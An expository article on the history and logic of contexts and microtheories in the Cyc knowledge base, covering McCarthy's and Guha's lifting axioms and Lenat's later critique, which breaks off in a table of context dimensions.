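# R. V. Guha's Contexts and Microtheories for Cyc

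## Cyc and McCarthy's idea of context, 1984 to 1990

Cyc is a knowledge base, a large store of common-sense statements about everyday life that people wrote by hand in a logical language so that a computer program could reason with them. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) began it in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. R. V. Guha joined in 1987 and became one of the project's leaders. By 1989 the store had grown too large to keep consistent as a whole, so the Cyc group split it into smaller bodies of statements, later called microtheories, each covering a domain with its own vocabulary and assumptions. Guha did most of the implementation, and in 1991 he presented a logic for microtheories in his Stanford dissertation under John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. McCarthy had by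 then spent several years on the more general idea of a context, which is an object that has a name in the logic and relative to which statements are true or false.

Lenat started Cyc because the programs of the early 1980s took too much labour to build and broke down on problems that their builders had not foreseen. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd 1985) proposed common sense as the remedy for both. A later article with the same short title (Lenat 1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Reference works leave such facts out because readers already know them. Lenat argued that a program could not learn them by reading either, because it needs them to understand what it reads. It must know something about boxes and pens, for instance, to see that "The box is in the pen" is not about a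 writing pen. So the group set out to write about a million axioms by hand, and hoped that the program could then learn from text. The initial budget was $50 million, according to *CYC*, a 1997 critical study by the philosopher Copeland. The program never learned from text as the group had hoped. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai 2025) quotes Yuxi Liu's figures for the project's forty years: about 30 million assertions, at a cost of $200 million.

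### Predicates, defaults and contradictions

A predicate is a word for a property or relation, and its arguments are the things it applies to. In above(lamp, table), the predicate is "above" and the arguments are the lamp and the table. An axiom is a statement the system takes as given, often a general one that begins "for all x". Cyc's early language stored a record for each thing, with slots for its properties. This was awkward for relations among three things, such as Austin being between Dallas and San Antonio. Lenat reports that it was also awkward for statements that apply only in some setting, such as that people who talk while driving need not make eye contact. The Cyc group moved to an extended version of predicate calculus, the standard logic of predicates and of "all" and "some".

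Nearly all everyday axioms have exceptions. Birds fly, but penguins and dead birds do not, and McCarthy added birds with their feet in concrete in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). Nobody can list every exception, so a default rule instead lets us conclude that a bird flies unless there is information to the contrary. Reasoning with such rules is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of axioms still follows when more are added.

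In classical logic, though, a single contradiction lets a program prove every statement that its language can express. Copeland shows this in two steps. Suppose a knowledge base contains both A and not-A, and let W be "the world ended ten minutes ago". From A it follows that "A or W" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true half. Not-A rules out the A half, so W follows. The same steps work for any other choice of W. With one more step, the derivation also works in Horn clauses, the simple form of rule for which Cyc's general inference mechanism was complete.

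In practice Cyc was somewhat safer than this suggests. Most of its assertions were defaults, and when two conflicted, the program compared the arguments on each side. Copeland complained that the criteria for preferring one argument to another were weak, so some conflicts would remain and someone would have to deal with them.

### The flat knowledge base and the decision of 1989

By Lenat's account, the group at first made every assertion as independent of its context as it could and put them all into one common pool. But an assertion can depend on its context, as does the one that you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, which presupposes adequate light and people who can see. It is wrong during heart surgery, and in total darkness you cannot see anything. In a common pool, this assertion needs a condition about light, another about surgery, and more as people think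 of them. Related assertions, most of which presuppose the same things, need such conditions too.

McCarthy's draft *Reifying Context* (January 1989) shows the same growth in a single axiom about crossing water by boat. The axiom has six variables and six conditions: the person is in the boat, the boat is at the starting point, the starting point is on the shore of a body of water, the destination is on the shore of the same body of water, the boat can navigate it, and nothing about the case is abnormal. McCarthy called every condition except the last trivial. The axiom still needed further qualification, and he doubted that the abnormality condition could easily cover it.

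Long axioms take work, but conflicting ones do more harm, because many simplifications that are useful separately contradict each other when combined. Yuret's 1997 web page *Microtheories* gives the example of a naive theory of physics beside a formal one. In the naive theory, say, a cart stops when you stop pushing it, while in the formal theory it rolls on until some force stops it. Both theories are useful, but if they share one pool of axioms, an engineer must either delete one or add conditions to both until neither is simple. Making each theory a microtheory avoids this, because each then has to be consistent only with itself.

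Lenat gives the fullest account of the change in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998). He writes that between 1984 and 1989 it became harder and harder to fit every fact and rule into the same flat "world". In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, the group introduced an explicit context mechanism, divided the knowledge base into hundreds of contexts and placed each assertion where it belonged. Each context had a name in Cyc's language, so the engineers could write statements about it. A context consisted of assumptions and content. An assumption such as "there is enough light" counted as a condition on every rule in the context, so the engineers had to write it only once.

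Lenat wrote this nine years later, and the figures are rough. He puts the word "rules" in quotation marks. Yuret cites more than a million assertions for 1990 and over 400,000 for the mid-1990s, of which fewer than 30,000 were rules for inference. The total fell partly because engineers replaced many axioms with more general ones. So 100,000 is best taken as a rough indication of scale.

The publications of 1990 narrow the date a little. According to Yuret, Lenat and Guha's 1990 book *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems* does not mention microtheories, while their midterm report introduces them. The report appeared that September in *AI Magazine*, Vol. 11 No. 3. The book most likely describes the system before the change. Yuret adds that Cyc's existing contents went into one default microtheory, the "most expressive microtheory", and that most assertions were still there at the time of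 the report. This is a little hard to reconcile with Lenat's description of a knowledge base divided into hundreds of contexts in 1989, unless one context was very large and most of the others were small.

Yuret also finds it remarkable that the engineers had kept so many assertions consistent without microtheories. This suggests that by 1989 avoiding contradictions had become too much work, even though contradictions had not made Cyc fail.

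### McCarthy's problem of generality

McCarthy came to the same difficulty from theory. Since the late 1950s he had wanted a database of common sense that any program could consult, and in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* he called finding a language for it the key problem of generality in AI. This is hard because every axiom presupposes a context, and a critic with a little ingenuity can devise a more general context in which the axiom fails. For example, if an axiom is meant to capture what follows from "The book is on the table", the critic can ask what may lie between the book and the table, or how much gravity a spacecraft needs before anything in it can be "on" anything else. Trying to answer all this in the axiom makes it far too long for ordinary use, where people leave out even the time and which table they mean.

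McCarthy concluded that there is no most general context, just as standard set theory has no most general set. His draft of January 1989 adds an example from science. Boyle's law relates the volume of a gas to its pressure. If a database had the law built in and volume was then found to depend on temperature too, the system would have to step outside its own general context and generalize. McCarthy argues from examples and does not prove the claim. In *Reifying Context*, an incomplete draft from November, McCarthy (1988) describes the denial of a universal context as the opinion on which the paper rests. As a design principle, this denial requires only that the system always be able to treat its current context as one among others.

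McCarthy's idea of formal contexts appears to date from after 1971, although *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* was published under the heading "1971 Turing Award Lecture". He never published the lecture itself, and the printed text is a postscript that he wrote in 1986. The lecture may also have had a different title, since the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *John McCarthy* gives it as "The Present State of Research on Artificial Intelligence". A March 1986 draft of the postscript, McCarthy's *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), includes a list of ideas for achieving generality, which gives 1958 for logic and 1977 for nonmonotonic reasoning, and marks the formalizing of contexts as "pending". In the draft, McCarthy proposes an extra context argument for predicates and functions, and remarks at the end that even this vague proposal is a lot more than anyone could have said in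 1971. The version he typeset on 27 May keeps the remark and adds the formula holds(p, C), meaning that the sentence p is true in context C. He was already interested in the subject by July 1976, the date of a file on "context dependent semantics" listed in the header of his *Notes on Formalized Contexts* (1986).

The drafts that followed contain many small examples. Watson is a doctor in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories and a psychologist in the context of the history of psychology. Dumbo is big in a context that compares him with mice and little in one that compares him with other elephants. McCarthy declined to define a context. He wanted a notion useful enough to build into robots and asked critics to judge it by its usefulness.

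He was less settled on how facts pass between contexts. In the notes of November 1986, whatever holds in a general context holds without exception in every more specialized one. The postscript and the draft of January 1989 make this a default and add a second default, that what holds in a specialized context also holds in a more general one unless something is abnormal. Both directions need exceptions. For example, the rule that birds fly presupposes an atmosphere, which a more general context may not supply.

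To reason inside a context, a program "enters" it. From holds(p, c) it goes to plain p, infers q by ordinary logic, then leaves and records holds(q, c). This looks like the familiar device of making an assumption and discharging it later, and one might ask why contexts should be anything more than assumptions. McCarthy's answer in the January 1989 draft uses two times of day. Let p be "I am in the office", c1 a context for five o'clock and c2 a context for six. From holds(p, c1) and holds(not p, c2) a program might infer that I left between five and six. Now replace the contexts with assumptions, so that c1 implies p and c2 implies not-p. All that this yields about c1 and c2 is that they are not both true, and the departure from the office is lost. (McCarthy calls the two implications equivalent to that conclusion; strictly, they imply it but do not follow from it.)

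### The "above" example

McCarthy (1990), in *Notes on contexts (for CYC)*, a short file from 12 June, applies the idea to the task that the Cyc group faced, writing common sense axioms simply by leaving arguments out. The setting is the blocks world, a table with toy blocks that AI researchers had long used as a test case. If one block is above another, and that one is above a third, the top block is above the bottom one:

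above(x, y) ∧ above(y, z) → above(x, z), for all x, y and z

Here ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "implies". Given a general definition of "transitive", the axiom shrinks to transitive(above).

But blocks move. To reason about moves McCarthy used the situation calculus, a notation in which facts hold in situations, that is, in states of the world at a moment. One block may be above another in one situation and beside it in the next, so each mention of "above" needs a situation s:

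if holds(above(x, y), s) and also holds(above(y, z), s), then holds(above(x, z), s), whatever s, x, y and z may be

The transitivity of "above" has nothing to do with time, but the situation argument s now appears in every clause. The short form transitive(above) can no longer be used either, unless someone writes a special version of "transitive" for situations. McCarthy conceded that this would be tolerable if it were the worst case, but said there were much more complex examples. The notes contain no such examples, though the boat axiom from the year before would be one.

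Contexts make the short form usable again. Let c0 be a fairly general context in which both the definition of "transitive" and transitive(above) hold. A program enters c0 and uses transitive(above) unchanged, while the system records that the reasoning took place in c0. Suppose a problem concerns one tower at one moment, with block A above B and B above C, and the tower's context specializes c0. The axiom also holds in the tower's context, so A is above C there. No step mentions a situation, because the context already fixes it.

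McCarthy called this carrying over "lifting" and wrote that a result can "be lifted" from c0 to any context that specializes it, if the other premises of the inference allow. In the tower example, the statement is lifted unchanged. In a context that has to keep several moments apart, above(A, B) would need its situation restored to mean the same thing, so lifting would include rewriting the statement. The draft of January 1989 already has such a rule for times, under which p holds in the version of a context that fixes the time at t exactly when "p at time t" holds in the context itself. Guha calls a rule that connects contexts in this way a lifting axiom.

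The notes of June 1990 use "holds" for both situations and contexts, although McCarthy had warned in 1989 against confusing the two. Guha's dissertation uses a separate symbol for contexts, ist (short for "is true"), which takes the context as its first argument. The fact about blocks becomes ist(c0, transitive(above)). This formula itself belongs to an outer context, which contains statements about c0.

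## The logic of contexts in Guha's dissertation, 1990 and 1991

Guha was using the symbol ist by February 1990, four months before McCarthy's notes on "above". In an email to McCarthy on 16 February, titled *some very preliminary ideas on emotions and lifting*, Guha (1990) tried applying lifting to happiness, sadness, fear and jealousy. McCarthy replied the next day, and Guha wrote back at length soon after. In the emails, the statement comes before the context, as in ist(p, c), although ist(c, p) later became the usual order.

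### Fred's graduation

Fred is at his graduation, and he is happy about becoming a graduate. Guha wrote this down at three levels of precision, each in its own context:

ist(c2, happy(Fred))

ist(c1, happy(Fred, FredsGraduation))

ist(c0, happy(Fred, graduate(Fred)))

In c2, what Fred is happy about goes without saying. In c1 the statement names the event but leaves open which aspect of it pleases him, and in c0 (no relation to the c0 of the blocks example) it names the fact itself. The short form is easier to reason with. But happy(Fred) is of no use in c1, where "happy" takes two arguments, until something supplies the second one. Guha's lifting axiom does this with a function called mainEvent:

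ist(c2, happy(x)) ≡ ist(c1, happy(x, mainEvent(x, c2)))

The sign ≡ means that the two sides are true in exactly the same cases. Given a person and a context, mainEvent returns the event left implicit for that person in that context. To lift happy(Fred), a program substitutes Fred for x and gets happy(Fred, mainEvent(Fred, c2)) in c1. If it also has the fact that mainEvent(Fred, c2) is FredsGraduation, it can write happy(Fred, FredsGraduation), which no longer mentions c2. The axiom also works in the other direction, but only for the main event, so if Fred is happy in c1 about his lunch, nothing follows in c2.

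McCarthy noticed that Guha had interchanged c1 and c2 in his first version. Guha suspected that the axiom was too general and considered making it a default.

### McCarthy's focus and the alumni gathering

McCarthy thought the email was on the right general track. He wanted to show it to Vladimir Lifschitz, who was good at finding unintended models of axioms, that is, interpretations that satisfy the axioms but are not what their author had in mind. He also suggested replacing mainEvent with a direct relation between the two contexts. One could write c2 = focus(c1, FredsGraduation), or else focusses(c2, FredsGraduation, c1), which makes c2 the version of c1 that concentrates on Fred's graduation. In Guha's rendering the lifting axiom then becomes

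ist(c2, happy(x)) ∧ focusses(c2, z, c1) ≡ ist(c1, happy(x, z))

(The ≡ is too strong here. If Fred is happy in c1 about his lunch, it makes his lunch a focus of c2. An arrow from left to right is enough.)

Neither man cared much whether to use a function or a relation, and both were content to have the two side by side. Guha objected that z does not depend on x. Suppose some alumni, who may have graduated in different years, meet and talk about how each of them felt at graduation. They can leave out the second argument of "happy", because anyone who knows the person knows which event is meant. If the conversation focuses on Fred's graduation, McCarthy's version makes every happy person in the room happy about Fred's graduation. With mainEvent(x, c2), each happy person is happy about his or her own graduation.

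So the rule that restores a missing argument may need to depend on both contexts and on all the remaining arguments. A relation can express this dependence as well as a function can, and Guha later wrote `focusses` with Fred as an additional argument.

### When an argument can go

Lifting restores an argument. Guha also asked when a program may drop an argument and move to the simpler context, and he found two easy cases.

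In one of the easy cases, the axioms don't use the argument. For example, suppose a happy person will enjoy a party, whatever event they are happy about. A program can then work out who will enjoy the party using happy(x), without an argument for the event. However, a new conclusion of the form happy(x) usually cannot be lifted out of the simpler context, because nothing there determines the event. In the other easy case, the argument is always the same. A theory of what people like to eat may have a predicate preferredFood with arguments for the food, the person and the meal. The axioms about breakfast all have "breakfast" as the third argument, so they can form a separate context without it, and restoring it is trivial.

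Most cases are harder, because an argument can be dropped only under some further assumption. For example, a guest who is happy about something may not enjoy the party if the hosts oppose it. The guest's friends are unlikely to oppose it, so the simple context can be used when they are the hosts. Guha doubted that a program could work out such assumptions itself, because the computation might be infeasible and often nobody knows precisely what the assumptions are.

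Guha was more hopeful about limiting what a program has to lift. If every statement in one theory were worth carrying into another, the builders should probably have merged the two. He expected most lifted statements to be ground formulae, which are about named individuals and contain no variables, and he could not think of a good example that required lifting anything else. Statements with variables are also harder to lift. A program can replace mainEvent(Fred, c2) with the name FredsGraduation, but it has no name to substitute for mainEvent(x, c2) when x is unspecified, so c1 is left with a term that refers to c2.

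If there is no outermost context, each pair of contexts still needs its own lifting axioms, and a hundred contexts make 9,900 ordered pairs. Guha remarked that this might be a good reason to assume by default that there is an outermost context. Each context would then need only two sets of axioms, one for lifting into the outermost context and one for lifting out of it, so a hundred contexts would need 200 sets. This default is compatible with McCarthy's denial of a universal context, provided the system can drop the assumption when it has to.

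### Context types

McCarthy and Guha disagreed more plainly about context types. Guha had noticed that c2 was a family of contexts. Two discussions of Fred may both use "happy" with one argument, though one concerns the time of his graduation and the other the time of his wedding. If both take place in c2, then c2 has two main events for Fred, and happy(Fred) can lift to the wrong one as easily as to the right one. The discussions therefore need separate contexts, but they share general axioms about happiness, such as that happy people are nice to those they like, which it would be tedious to repeat for every conversation.

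Guha therefore wanted a class of all contexts in which "happy" takes one argument, with the general axioms attached to the class. He called such classes context types, or "general microtheories" in his thesis proposal. He compared them to theories in the philosophy of science, where a theory is a collection of general laws, such as f = ma, that mention no particular body. McCarthy was doubtful. He found one paragraph about them unclear and said he would like to get by with just contexts.

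In his reply, Guha argues for types and also shows a difficulty with them. Ideally, every axiom of a type would hold in every context of that type. But a context can belong to several types, and one type may change the form of another's axioms. A type with axioms about furniture, which might be relevant if Fred sat on a nail during the ceremony, leaves the other axioms unchanged. But if a type uses the situation calculus, the axiom about being nice needs a situation, as "above" did. Guha's partial remedy was to write the general axioms in deliberately vague temporal words, such as "after" and "ceases", and to translate them once the context's treatment of time was fixed.

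This moves partway towards McCarthy's position. If even the step from a type to its members involves rewriting, that step is a kind of lifting, and the type could just as well be treated as another context. The published summaries of the dissertation describe contexts and the lifting rules between them, but do not mention types as a separate kind of thing.

### Contexts as rich objects

The dissertation appeared as a Stanford technical report in 1991, though some later works date it 1992. McCarthy's own notes on contexts came out two years after the report, and in them he admitted that he had dithered while Guha wrote his dissertation. McCarthy (1996), in *A Logical AI Approach to Context*, lists the dissertation among the fuller treatments of the formalism.

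*Contexts and Situations* (Surav 1994), a master's thesis from Bilkent University, describes the logic in detail. Guha started from first-order logic (standard predicate calculus) and added a set of objects called contexts. A formula can therefore name a context, state facts about it and relate it to other contexts. Contexts are rich objects, which means that a system can have some facts about them, but nobody can define or completely describe them.

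The emails show why this is useful. Guha considered treating a context as a function of whatever it leaves implicit, such as a time and a main event. If someone later notices that the context also leaves a place implicit, the function needs a third argument, and every formula that mentions it has to change. If the context is a rich object, one can just add another statement about it. Guha recommended the same for actions. Instead of adding arguments to kill(Fred, Joe, Gun), one can introduce an object, Killing001, and state separately that Fred performed it. He thought no predicate should have more than five or six arguments, since one that seems to need seven probably needs many more.

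Surav notes that McCarthy, too, thought it probably wrong to equate a context with a set of axioms, even an infinite one. Some contexts are poorer, however, and a simple microtheory may be possible to describe completely. One microtheory is a "Commonsense Micro-Theory of Money", which contains naive knowledge about buying and selling.

### Vocabulary, truth and proof

In ordinary first-order logic, a predicate takes the same number of arguments throughout the language. Guha needs that number to vary between contexts, because "happy" takes one argument in c2 and two in c1. He solves this with what he calls a context structure, which Surav considers the most important part of the construction. Intuitively, it defines how a context describes the world. The vocabulary determines the grammar and meaning of each predicate and function specific to a microtheory.

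Two medical programs of the period, Mycin and Oncocin, show how much this can matter. Their subjects overlap a good deal, but only Oncocin has a concept of time. A statement about when a symptom began would be meaningless in a Mycin context, rather than false, because the words for it are missing. Yoav Shoham's logic of contexts, also from 1991, instead gives every proposition a meaning in every context and lets only its truth vary.

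With its outer context c′ written in front, ist(c, p) becomes

c′: ist(c, p)

Guha's logic allows contexts to be nested like this to any depth. Lifting axioms also belong to an outer context because they mention two contexts at once. This placement mattered later, when critics derived a paradox from lifting.

Guha gives a proof theory for the logic and shows that it can do the essentials of lifting. A short example from McCarthy (1993), *Notes on Formalizing Context*, shows what such a proof looks like. Surav and Akman (1995) set out its axioms in *Modeling Context with Situations*. The example returns to "above" and includes the rewriting that the notes of 1990 left out.

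A context called Above-Theory contains the axiom that if x is on y, then x is above y, with no mention of situations. In a second context, c, every such statement has a situation as an extra argument. For each situation s there is also a context, context-of(s), which is c with the situation fixed at s. Three axioms in the outer context connect them:

- on(x, y, s) is true in c exactly when on(x, y) is true in context-of(s).
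- above(x, y, s) is true in c exactly when above(x, y) is true in context-of(s).
- Whatever is true in Above-Theory is true in context-of(s), for every s.

Suppose that on(A, B, S0) is true in c. By the axiom for "on", on(A, B) is true in context-of(S0). By the axiom about Above-Theory, the rule from "on" to "above" also holds in that context. A program can enter context-of(S0), infer above(A, B) by ordinary logic and leave. The axiom for "above" then adds the situation argument back, so above(A, B, S0) is true in c.

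In this proof, the general rule, including its variables, moves unchanged. Only the statements about blocks A and B gain or lose an argument, much as Guha had expected ground formulae to do.

### Three principles of lifting

A lifted statement has to keep its meaning, but in the target context the word "all" may range over different things, a name may stand for a different object, and a predicate may take different arguments. Surav sorts Guha's ideas for handling these differences into three principles.

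Default coreference saves the most work. Contexts differ but overlap a great deal, so most terms mean the same thing in both. A program may therefore assume that a term or formula needs no change between contexts unless a change is explicitly specified. If two microtheories share a thousand words and three of them differ in meaning, someone has to write lifting axioms only for those three. The weakness of the principle is that a program will treat any difference nobody has recorded as agreement.

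By the principle of compositional lifting, it should be enough to write a lifting axiom for a predicate and leave whole sentences to the system. Suppose that in c1 "tall" takes one argument, and in c2 it takes a second one for the group with which one compares the person. The axiom is

ist(c1, tall(x)) → ist(c2, tall(x, Person)), for all x

The system needs no separate axiom to lift a conjunction. If tall(A) ∧ tall(B) is true in c1, the system splits it into tall(A) and tall(B), lifts each by the axiom, and joins the results, so tall(A, Person) ∧ tall(B, Person) is true in c2.

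A sentence with "and" is easy to lift because both of its halves must be true. "A or B is tall" may be true in c1 even if c1 doesn't determine which of them is tall, so neither half can be lifted on its own. The axiom doesn't lift "A is not tall" either, since an implication from tall(x) implies nothing about people who are not tall. To cover such sentences, the system has to treat the axiom as a translation rule that it may apply inside a sentence. Guha's 1990 email gives explicit rules for this. The system lifts "p or q" by lifting p and q separately and joining the results with "or", and it lifts "not p" by lifting p and putting "not" in front.

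The remaining principle, coherence, deals with a problem that the other two can cause. In c2 the second argument of "tall" is a group, as in tall(Fred, SoccerPlayer). In a third context, c3, it might be a degree, as in tall(Fred, Very). If a program lifts both statements unchanged into a fourth context, it will treat "tall" as meaning the same in each. Given the otherwise harmless rule that whoever is tall for a member of a group belongs to that group, the program will then conclude that Fred is a member of Very. Default coreference alone would permit this. The lifting axioms must therefore ensure that "tall" has one sense throughout the fourth context, for instance by renaming one of the two senses.

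The problem arises because Guha's lifting is entirely syntactic. It works on symbols, and the symbol "tall" is the same in both statements. Surav and Akman preferred to build contexts out of situation theory, a mathematical theory of meaning and information in which a relation keeps the same arguments everywhere. "Tall" with a group and "tall" with a degree would then have to be two relations from the start. But lifting could no longer change the number of arguments, so one would have to record separately, for example, the time at which one block is on another. Since Guha wanted contexts largely so that people could leave arguments out, he had good reason to accept the risk of confusion and guard against it.

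### Why lifting has to be a matter of defaults

Both McCarthy and Guha made lifting nonmonotonic. In symbols, McCarthy's default for lifting a statement from a context c1 to a more general context c2 is

c1 ≤ c2 ∧ ist(c1, p) ∧ ¬ab(c1, c2, p) → ist(c2, p)

Here c1 ≤ c2 means that c2 is at least as general as c1, ¬ means "not", and ab(c1, c2, p) means that something is abnormal about lifting p from c1 to c2. McCarthy proposed applying the rule with circumscription, a method of reasoning that assumes as few abnormalities as the known facts allow. Guha stated his lifting rules as defaults.

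One of Guha's examples shows why a strict rule would fail. In a house fire you save the children first, but in a workplace fire you may start with a file of letters. The workplace rule presupposes that there are no children in the building, as Surav points out in a note. Someone who writes a lifting axiom from "workplaces" to "this office" is unlikely to consider that a colleague might bring a daughter to work. Because a context is a rich object, no list of its presuppositions is ever complete, so no lifting axiom could mention them all.

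Strict lifting would also bring back the contradictions that the Cyc group had split its knowledge base to avoid. If a strict axiom lifted everything from the naive theory of physics into the formal one, the formal theory would imply that the cart both stops and keeps rolling. With a default, the program lifts the statement about the cart only as long as nothing in the formal theory contradicts it.

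A program that works this way may have to take back conclusions. For example, it might lift happy(Fred) to happiness about the graduation, then learn that Fred slept through the ceremony and is happy about lunch. Under the strict ≡ of the first email, it would have to give up happy(Fred) in c2, the claim that the graduation was the main event, or the axiom. If the axiom is a default, as Guha suggested in the same email, the program can treat Fred as an exception and keep all three.

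## Microtheories in the Cyc system, from 1989 on

Guha's lifting axioms can rewrite a statement when moving it from one context to another. Cyc itself mostly used a simpler method, in which a specific microtheory inherited statements unchanged from more general ones.

### Assumptions, content and inheritance

A microtheory's assumptions apply to all of its content, which can save a lot of writing. Lenat lists more than twenty assumptions behind the rule that you should carry an umbrella if it is raining outside, including that you have a free hand, that there is no hurricane and that the rain is not ammonia. The engineers did not need to know them all. An engineer could put rules that seemed to make roughly the same assumptions in one microtheory and describe it with a comment such as "dining in a restaurant".

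The relation genlMt connects the microtheories. The formula genlMt(m1, m2) means that m2 is more general than m1, so everything in m2 is also available in m1. One microtheory can inherit from several others. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of CanadianProfessionalHockey, which specializes CanadianSports, ProfessionalSports, Hockey, Post1900 and RealWorld. The microtheories therefore form a directed graph rather than a tree. The most general one is the BaseKB. Every other microtheory inherits its contents, so the BaseKB should contain very little.

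A specific context can inherit rules from a more general one without rewriting them, because it normally satisfies the general context's assumptions. For example, a baseball game usually meets the assumptions behind a rule about sporting events.

A microtheory has to be consistent with itself and with what it inherits, but microtheories in separate branches of the graph may contradict each other. Robert Kahlert of Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, and Jennifer Sullivan recommended this feature to scholars in the humanities in *Microtheories*, an undated paper that cites work from as late as 2005. Their main example comes from the Edda, a collection of Old Norse poems. The hero Sigurd dies in a forest in one poem, in a hall in another and in bed in a third. With a microtheory for each poem, Cyc can store all three deaths. A query can use ist to ask for the place of death in two of the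 poems, and Cyc works out the two answers without mixing their premises. But a microtheory that inherited from all three poems would be inconsistent, and any statement would follow in it.

Kahlert and Sullivan also report that a specific microtheory had to inherit all the facts of a more general one or none of them. For example, if one poem lacks a character that the others share, someone has to move the facts about that character into a separate microtheory and link only the other poems to it. But Lenat calls inheritance a default, because a statement in the specific microtheory can override an inherited one. The two accounts are probably compatible. Lenat and Marcus explain that Cyc prefers the more specific argument when arguments conflict, so an inherited default could be overridden but remain available in the microtheory.

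This affects one of Lenat's own examples, in which genlMt links Newtonian physics, the more precise theory, to naive physics. The Newtonian microtheory would then inherit the claim that a cart stops when you stop pushing it, and would rely on a more specific argument to defeat that claim. Lenat also uses genlMt to link the 1920s to the twentieth century, a longer period that contains them, and human activities to animal activities, which cover a broader class of actors. He came to regard it as naive to have used one vague relation for such different links.

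### Entering knowledge and searching it

According to Lenat, microtheories let knowledge engineers write shorter assertions and often find a similar one nearby to copy and edit. But the engineers had to choose or create the right microtheory for each assertion, which could take longer than writing the assertion itself. A careless choice caused wrong answers later. Some engineers ignored the mechanism, which resulted in a few enormous microtheories.

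Microtheories were meant to speed up search, on the idea that facts in the same microtheory are more likely to be useful together. A program asked whether Iran might use biological weapons against Iraq should not spend time working out whether Nelson Mandela is a piece of lawn furniture. Lenat gives no timings, though, and Cyc had other ways of saving time, so it is hard to say how much of its speed came from contexts. Lenat and Marcus count 20 special-purpose reasoning modules in 1989 and over 1,100 in 2023, including one that handles chains such as Austin being in Texas and Texas in the United States.

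Both uses depend on the size of the microtheories. Large ones contain a lot that is irrelevant, but if they are too small, nearly every inference has to lift something. Lenat suggests about √n contexts for n assertions. One way to derive this is to imagine an engineer looking through a list of k contexts and then through the assertions in one of them. That takes up to k + n/k steps, which is smallest when k = √n. A million assertions would call for a thousand contexts of a thousand assertions each.

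### Problem solving contexts and Car Selection

A question often needs facts from several microtheories that do not inherit from one another. Guha handled such questions with a problem solving context, a temporary context for one query or a group of related queries. Surav outlines the method. As an invented example, suppose someone asks whether the Smiths can afford a certain station wagon.

1. Cyc creates a new, empty context for the question.
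2. It lifts in what the question needs. A microtheory about household finances supplies budget(Smiths, 10000), and one about buying supplies the rule that a family can afford a car if some dealer's price is within its budget. Both can stay as they are.
3. A microtheory about one dealer, Hill Motors, contains price(Wagon, 9000), because there the dealer goes without saying. The buying rule needs the dealer, so a lifting axiom restores the argument and gives price(Wagon, HillMotors, 9000).
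4. Cyc reasons inside the new context by ordinary logic. Since 9,000 is less than 10,000, the Smiths can afford the wagon.
5. Cyc returns the answer and discards the context.

The search is small because the context contains little besides what the question needs. Any contradictions between the three microtheories on other subjects also matter less, provided that Cyc leaves those subjects out. The second step is the hard one, because something has to determine which facts are relevant before Cyc starts reasoning with them.

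Guha's dissertation demonstrates lifting and the practical use of contexts mainly on Car Selection, a large module of Cyc. Surav refers readers to pages 67 to 140 and 165 to 178 for the examples, which he leaves out of his own thesis because each involves many related microtheories. Choosing a car is a reasonable test for the method because it combines facts about prices, engines and the buyer's needs, which people would normally write down separately. Surav includes a theory of what to look for when buying a car in his list of typical microtheories.

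Guha's logic allows contexts to be nested to any depth, but Surav notes that Cyc basically used two levels. A default outer level held the lifting axioms and general facts, and the microtheories were below it. Cyc also built each problem solving context below the outer level, unless a single microtheory was enough to answer the question. Deeper nesting is useful for statements such as what Fred believes that Joe remembers. Lenat says that most of Cyc's knowledge was not of this kind, so two levels may have been enough for most purposes.

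### Lenat's verdict in 1998

Surav wrote in 1994 that Guha's proposal worked fine in Cyc. In 1998 Lenat, who ran the project, judged the work of 1989 to 1991 inadequate. Lenat's judgement deserves more weight, since he was describing years of use and Surav was summarizing the dissertation. Lenat had a new scheme to recommend, which may have made him more critical of the old one. But he was also criticizing his own project, and he still believed that a system as large as Cyc could not have existed without contexts.

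Lenat's first complaint was that lifting, or using a statement from one context in another, took so much computation that Cyc only ever permitted trivial cases. Before lifting a statement, a program should check that the assumptions of the two contexts are compatible. In predicate calculus, no procedure can settle every question of that kind. Many of the assumptions are also irrelevant to the statement being lifted. Suppose a context about rainy days assumes that people can use their arms and their feet. The first assumption matters for carrying an umbrella and the second for wiping your feet on the mat. If both belong to the whole context, a program cannot lift the umbrella rule to a case about someone in an electric wheelchair, although the rule still holds there. Lenat proposed stating such conditions as exceptions to individual rules.

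A statement may also need rewriting when it is lifted into another context. In a context about infantry combat, "almost everyone over 30 has a wife" may be true because everyone mentioned there is a male soldier. In a military context that includes women, it has to become "almost every man over 30 has a wife". In a context that is neither military nor male, it becomes "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife". A program can make these changes only if someone has written down that people in the first context are male infantry soldiers. Lenat reports that the engineers did very little of this work, partly because lifting was so limited that the work brought little short-term benefit. Without those written assumptions, Cyc could not have lifted much more.

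It was also hard to decide where a statement or a question belonged. In Lenat's example, "P implies Q" is in context C1, P is in C2, and someone asks about Q in C3. For instance, C1 could be a microtheory about driving, with the rule that if the airport road is icy, it is dangerous. C2 could be today's weather report, which says that the road is icy. Someone planning a trip in C3 asks whether the road is dangerous.

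Cyc answers a query in C3 using only C3 and what it inherits. If C3 inherits the rule from C1 but not the fact from C2, Cyc cannot draw the conclusion, even though the knowledge base contains both. Programmers have the same trouble when one package in a large program cannot use something defined in another.

Each repair has a drawback. The engineers can make C3 inherit from C2, but then it inherits the whole weather report, including anything that conflicts with C3. They can write a lifting axiom for the one fact, but Cyc could not handle many of those. Or they can move the fact to a very general microtheory, where every question can use it, but if everyone does this, Cyc returns to the flat knowledge base of 1989. Lenat complained of this habit, calling it "all-in-BaseKB laziness".

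### Twelve dimensions of context

Lenat's remedy was to describe a context by its position in a twelve-dimensional space, in addition to any name it might have. He began with over a hundred candidate dimensions and repeatedly merged the two most closely related, until no close pairs remained.

| Dimension | Example of a value |
|---|---|
| Time | the 1920s |
| Type of time | just after eating |
| Place | Paris |
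| Type of place | in bed |
| Culture of the people involved | urban |
| Sophistication or security | known only to medical specialists |
| Topic | shipwrecks |
| Granularity | objects between 1 mm and 10 m long |
| Modality (whose belief, wish or fiction it is) | what Fred believes |
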